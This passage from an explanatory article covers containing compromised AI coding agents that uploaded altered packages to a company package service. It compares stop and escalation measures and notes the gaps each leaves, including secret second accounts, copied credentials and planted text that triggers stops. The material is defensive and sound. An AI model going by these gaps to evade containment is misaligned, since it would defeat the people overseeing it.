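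Interruptions can do harm, so the owner needs a way to end one immediately and should leave out any caller whose failure could hurt someone. Refusing one caller at a time, chosen from the log, is safer and shows exactly what depends on that caller, but it is possible only if the service can tell its callers apart. For jobs that run once a year, asking the people who know about them, such as finance staff for year-end jobs, is probably more reliable than either method.

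### Stops and fallbacks agreed in advance

Saul recommends listing the possible measures for each component, the harm each would do to the business, and who may accept that harm. The measures he gives are revoking access, rolling back to an earlier version, isolating the component, disabling it, and switching to a fallback.

The agent's owner should also say when the agent can safely stop. An agent that summarises reports can stop at any time, but stopping one that is moving customer records between databases might leave the records split between them. Its owner may ask responders to let it finish the current batch, or provide a script that undoes the batch.

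For a package service, a sensible fallback is a second, read-only copy that holds the packages in regular use. Its credentials and signing key must be different from those of the main service, or an intruder who takes over one can enter the other. It should also wait before copying new packages, so that a delay of 24 hours, for example, gives the company a day to notice an altered package before it reaches the fallback. Security fixes will also arrive a day late, so the owner needs a way to add urgent ones by hand.

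The fallback must be able to handle all the workloads that switch to it. If 34 workloads switch to a server built for five, the company will have a second outage.

### Forty workloads, six of them agents

Suppose 40 workloads use a company's package service, and six of them are coding agents. The other 34 include training jobs, nightly builds and the system that releases updates to the company's online shop. At 14:00, responders receive an alert that one agent has uploaded altered versions of several libraries. They want to stop all six agents because the agents run the same model on similar tasks and can read one another's notes.

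The agents run on their own group of machines. The package service looks up each credential in a central record and caches the result for up to a minute. The table compares five measures, using illustrative times. Revoking six separate credentials is possible only if the company has given each agent its own.

| Measure | Who stops | How fast | What access remains | What evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
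| Stop the six runs | The six agents | About a minute, unless a scheduler restarts them | Anyone with a copy of a credential can still use it | The agents' memory, and their local files if the system deletes the containers |
| Revoke the credential shared by all 40 | All 40, when they next need a package | Up to a minute | The agents keep running and can use other services, or any other account they hold on this one | None directly, though an agent that is still running can delete its own files |
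| Revoke six separate credentials | The six agents, for packages only | Up to a minute | The same as for the shared credential | The same as for the shared credential |
| Block the agents' network path to the service | The six agents, for packages only | Seconds for new connections, longer for open ones | The credentials work from any other machine, and the agents can use other services | The service no longer logs what the agents attempt, though the firewall may |
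| Take the service offline | All 40, when they next need a package | A few minutes | The agents keep running and can use other services | The service's memory, unless someone copies it first |

Revoking the shared credential has the same effect on the agents as revoking six separate ones, but it also cuts off 34 uninvolved workloads. If one person needs five minutes to give each workload a new credential and check that it works, restoring all 34 takes 170 minutes, or nearly three hours. An urgent fix to the online shop would have to wait unless someone had put the release system first in the queue. Creating six separate credentials in advance would have taken half an hour.

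Even with a shared credential, responders can stop only the agents by stopping their runs or by blocking their network path, since the agents have their own machines. They could then leave the credential active while they move the other 34 workloads to a new one. This avoids an outage, but for nearly three hours the old credential would work for anyone who had copied it to another machine. If there are signs that an agent has done that, the responders can't wait for the move to finish before revoking the old credential.

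Companies can't always rely on the network block. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argues in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that containing agents has to work on what they are authorised to do "rather than network segments". In the example, the block would fail if the agents shared machines with the nightly builds.

Responders also have to withdraw everything the six agents uploaded, because the first four measures leave it on the service. They can find those uploads in the log if the agents have separate credentials, but with a shared credential they must check the uploads of all 40 workloads or rely on network addresses.

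If an agent has gained administrator access, the whole service has to go offline, as it did at OpenAI in July.

Suspending the six runs is better than ending them, where the system allows it. A suspended program can't act, but its memory stays intact for investigators to copy. However, Saul warns that there will be no record of an agent's prompts and decisions unless someone was recording them before the incident.

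### The case for stopping first

The main argument for stopping before asking anyone is speed. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that an agent with access to a database and the internet can copy out a table before controls designed for human activity react. Cloudflare sells controls of this kind, but the timing is plausible. An agent making one call a second makes 900 calls in the 15 minutes it might take to reach an owner.

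A second argument for making stopping the default is that people who pause to think often decide to do nothing. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious evaluation they had already identified didn't need to stop. A default rule would have removed that choice.

Stopping a run by mistake also usually costs far less than a theft or payment that nobody can reverse.

### The case for asking first

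Saul has seen the opposite mistake, where companies improvise during incidents and, he writes, "the containment action causes more damage than the attacker". Rolling back a model can break services that depend on the newer version, and isolating a database that agents search can take down the product built on it. He blames this on teams that hadn't worked out these dependencies before they had to decide.

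A hasty shutdown can also destroy evidence of how the agent got in. Without that evidence, responders may restore the service with the same weakness.

The stop may also be incomplete. Suppose responders revoke the six credentials, see the uploads end, and stop investigating, but one agent had created a second account the day before. They have lost the alert, their best clue to the agent's activity, while the second account still works. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders search only superficially for other signs of an incident, it may continue elsewhere unnoticed. This is a good argument for searching further but a weak one for leaving the agent running, because responders can search while it is suspended.

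### Testing the compromise

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the stop-first argument is strongest for a single agent, while most of Saul's examples concern components that other work depends on. One compromise is to authorise a narrow stop in advance and consult the owner about anything wider.

A rough calculation shows when this makes sense. Responders shouldn't wait for the owner if:

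chance the alert is right × damage per minute × minutes of waiting > cost of the stop

The damage here includes only what the stop would prevent. Suppose the alert in the example has an even chance of being right, the agents could do $200 of damage a minute, and the owner will take 15 minutes to answer. Waiting would cost $1,500 on average. Responders should therefore suspend the six runs at once if that wastes $300 of work, but ask the owner before taking the service offline if that costs $20,000.

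If one of the agents may have administrator access and the damage could reach $4,000 a minute, waiting could cost $30,000, so even the wide stop should happen immediately. The compromise therefore needs an exception for cases where an agent may control the shared service itself.

Nobody will know these numbers accurately during an incident, and one theft may do all its damage in the first minute. But the owners can estimate in advance how much harm each stop would cause, which is the number responders are least able to guess at night.

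Another weakness of the compromise is that even a narrow stop can do damage, as the half-moved customer records show. Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that were using its output. Agent owners have to identify such agents beforehand and choose a safer way to stop them.

The agreement also depends on having a way to stop the agents without interrupting other workloads. If the agents share a credential and machines with everyone else, stopping their runs may be the only way to do that. This can fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. The responder would then have to choose between waiting and interrupting all 40 workloads, which is the choice the agreement was supposed to avoid.

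Finally, anyone who learns what sets off the stop can use it to disrupt the company's work. An outsider could repeatedly plant text that makes agents misbehave just enough to trigger it. This is a nuisance if each stop costs $300, but it would be serious if the automatic stop took down the whole service, which is another reason to keep automatic stops narrow.

The compromise works reasonably well, especially where the company has already given its agents separate identities, but it helps little where everything is shared.

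### Four layers at once

In September 2026, AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance that favours fast action on several fronts. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, the main authors were Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS. When something goes wrong, they want containment to act on four layers at the same time:

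- Identity: revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
- Network: block its outgoing connections.
- Tools: disable its tools and freeze its current state.
- Data: restrict access to data and record more in the logs.

They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically, without human confirmation, when it crosses a set threshold. They reason that a warning that may make a person reconsider won't have that effect on an agent.

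One layer isn't enough, because every measure in the forty-workload table leaves some access open. Together, the four layers close most of these gaps, but they don't remove the altered packages. The first layer would also miss an account that nobody knows about, although the network block might still keep the agent from using it.

If each agent has its own credential, network rules and tools, responders can apply all four layers to six agents without stopping the other 34 workloads. But if all 40 share a credential, acting on the identity layer cuts off all of them, and an automatic rule copied from the guidance would cause the outage that Saul warns about. A company should check that it can apply each layer to one agent alone before it lets a program trigger all four.

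The order of containment steps may matter even when they are only seconds apart. Logging should increase first, so that it captures the agent's last actions. Freezing the agent before blocking its connections avoids the problem in NIST's example, where the lost connection triggered the damage.

*Agentic security*, AWS's own summary, describes a tiered response in which some behaviour calls for immediate containment and other behaviour needs human judgment. This is more cautious than the image of four layers acting at once suggests, and it is close to the compromise above. The summary doesn't say which behaviour belongs in which tier, so each company has to decide.

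Thresholds are hard to set for a new agent. Help Net Security reports a recommendation to wait for at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning the detection rules, and points out that the riskiest agents are running during that month. A company can use fixed rules in the meantime. In the example, the agents have no reason to upload anything, so the first upload could trigger the stop without any statistics.

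The guidance is expert advice, and neither summary reports a test of it. AWS also sells monitoring products for agents, and the SANS Institute labels AWS's session on the same subject as sponsored. Readers can check the argument for several layers without trusting either organisation, by looking at the gaps that each measure leaves.

### Who decides when the owner can't be reached

Saul recommends setting approval levels by the effect on the business as well as by technical severity. A scale in NIST's 2012 guide could help. It rates an incident's effect as low if every critical service still works but less efficiently, medium if some users have lost a critical service, and high if nobody can use it. The scale was designed to rate the harm from an incident, but it works equally well for harm from the response.

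For the company in the example, the agreement might look like this:

| Action | Likely effect | Who may order it | If the owner doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an agent, revoke its own credential or block its network path | Low | An automatic rule or the responder on duty | The responder acts anyway and informs the owner afterwards |
| Withdraw packages that an agent uploaded | Low | The responder on duty | The same |
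| Revoke a credential shared by all 40 workloads | Medium | The service's owner or deputy | The incident lead decides after 15 minutes |
| Take the service offline | Medium or high | The service's owner or deputy, or a senior manager if the shop would suffer | The incident lead decides after 15 minutes, or at once if an agent may have administrator access |
| Restore the service | Depends on the repair | The owner and the incident lead together | The service stays off, and dependants use the fallback |

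The 15-minute wait comes from the 2012 guide's advice for a slightly different problem, in which the response team itself doesn't answer. The caller tries again, waits perhaps 15 minutes, then contacts the team's manager, and continues up the management chain until somebody responds. Revision 3's entry on escalation gives no waiting time.

Using that procedure with service owners could take too long, because three unanswered levels would use up 45 minutes. The company's agreement therefore limits the total wait and then gives the decision to someone already working on the incident. The responder can call the deputy and the manager at the same time as the owner. The narrow stop is in force during the wait, which makes the wait less dangerous.

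The incident lead needs to know that the company will accept a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the lead may keep calling people to avoid responsibility. Writing the consequences of each stop into the agreement helps, because the owner will have accepted them in advance.

The last row requires two people because a mistaken stop is easier to correct than a mistaken restart. The owner has a strong reason to bring the service back quickly, and the incident lead is more likely to know what the agents left behind.

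### Rehearsing the agreement

Saul wants the engineers who build the models and the people who run the business to take part in rehearsals. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through an invented incident and say what each of them would do. This takes an afternoon and reveals disagreements, such as when two people each believe the other can approve an outage.

Discussion alone won't show whether the stop works. Microsoft recommends practising the real steps, which include disabling an agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its mistakes, such as a large number of tickets created in error. For the company in the example, a useful drill would suspend one agent, revoke its credential and confirm that the other 39 workloads were unaffected. Another would move several builds to the fallback for an hour, which also serves as a planned interruption and may reveal a dependant missing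 from the inventory.

The drill should include a call to the owner outside working hours. If the owner takes 40 minutes to answer and the deputy has left the company, the agreement needs correcting before a real incident.

### Conditions for restoring service

The owners should also agree in advance on the conditions for restoring a service, because everyone will be impatient by then. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of tampering before using them, fixing the cause of the incident before the system goes back into use, and restoring essential services in the right order. They also recommend working with system owners to confirm that the restored systems run normally, and monitoring them afterwards.

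In the example, the company would compare every package with a copy from before the first suspicious upload and replace the service's signing key if an agent could have read it. It would delete accounts that nobody can explain and give each workload its own credential. It would reconnect the online shop's release system first, then the builds and training jobs, and finally the six agents, one at a time and with permission only to download.

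Temporary measures also need a review date. If the network block is meant to last four hours and nobody checks on it, the agents' owner may find it a month later and remove it without knowing why it was there. An automatic expiry would be worse, because it could restore the agents' access during the investigation. It is safer to remind the incident lead after four hours and keep the block in place until the lead and the agents' owner agree to lift it.
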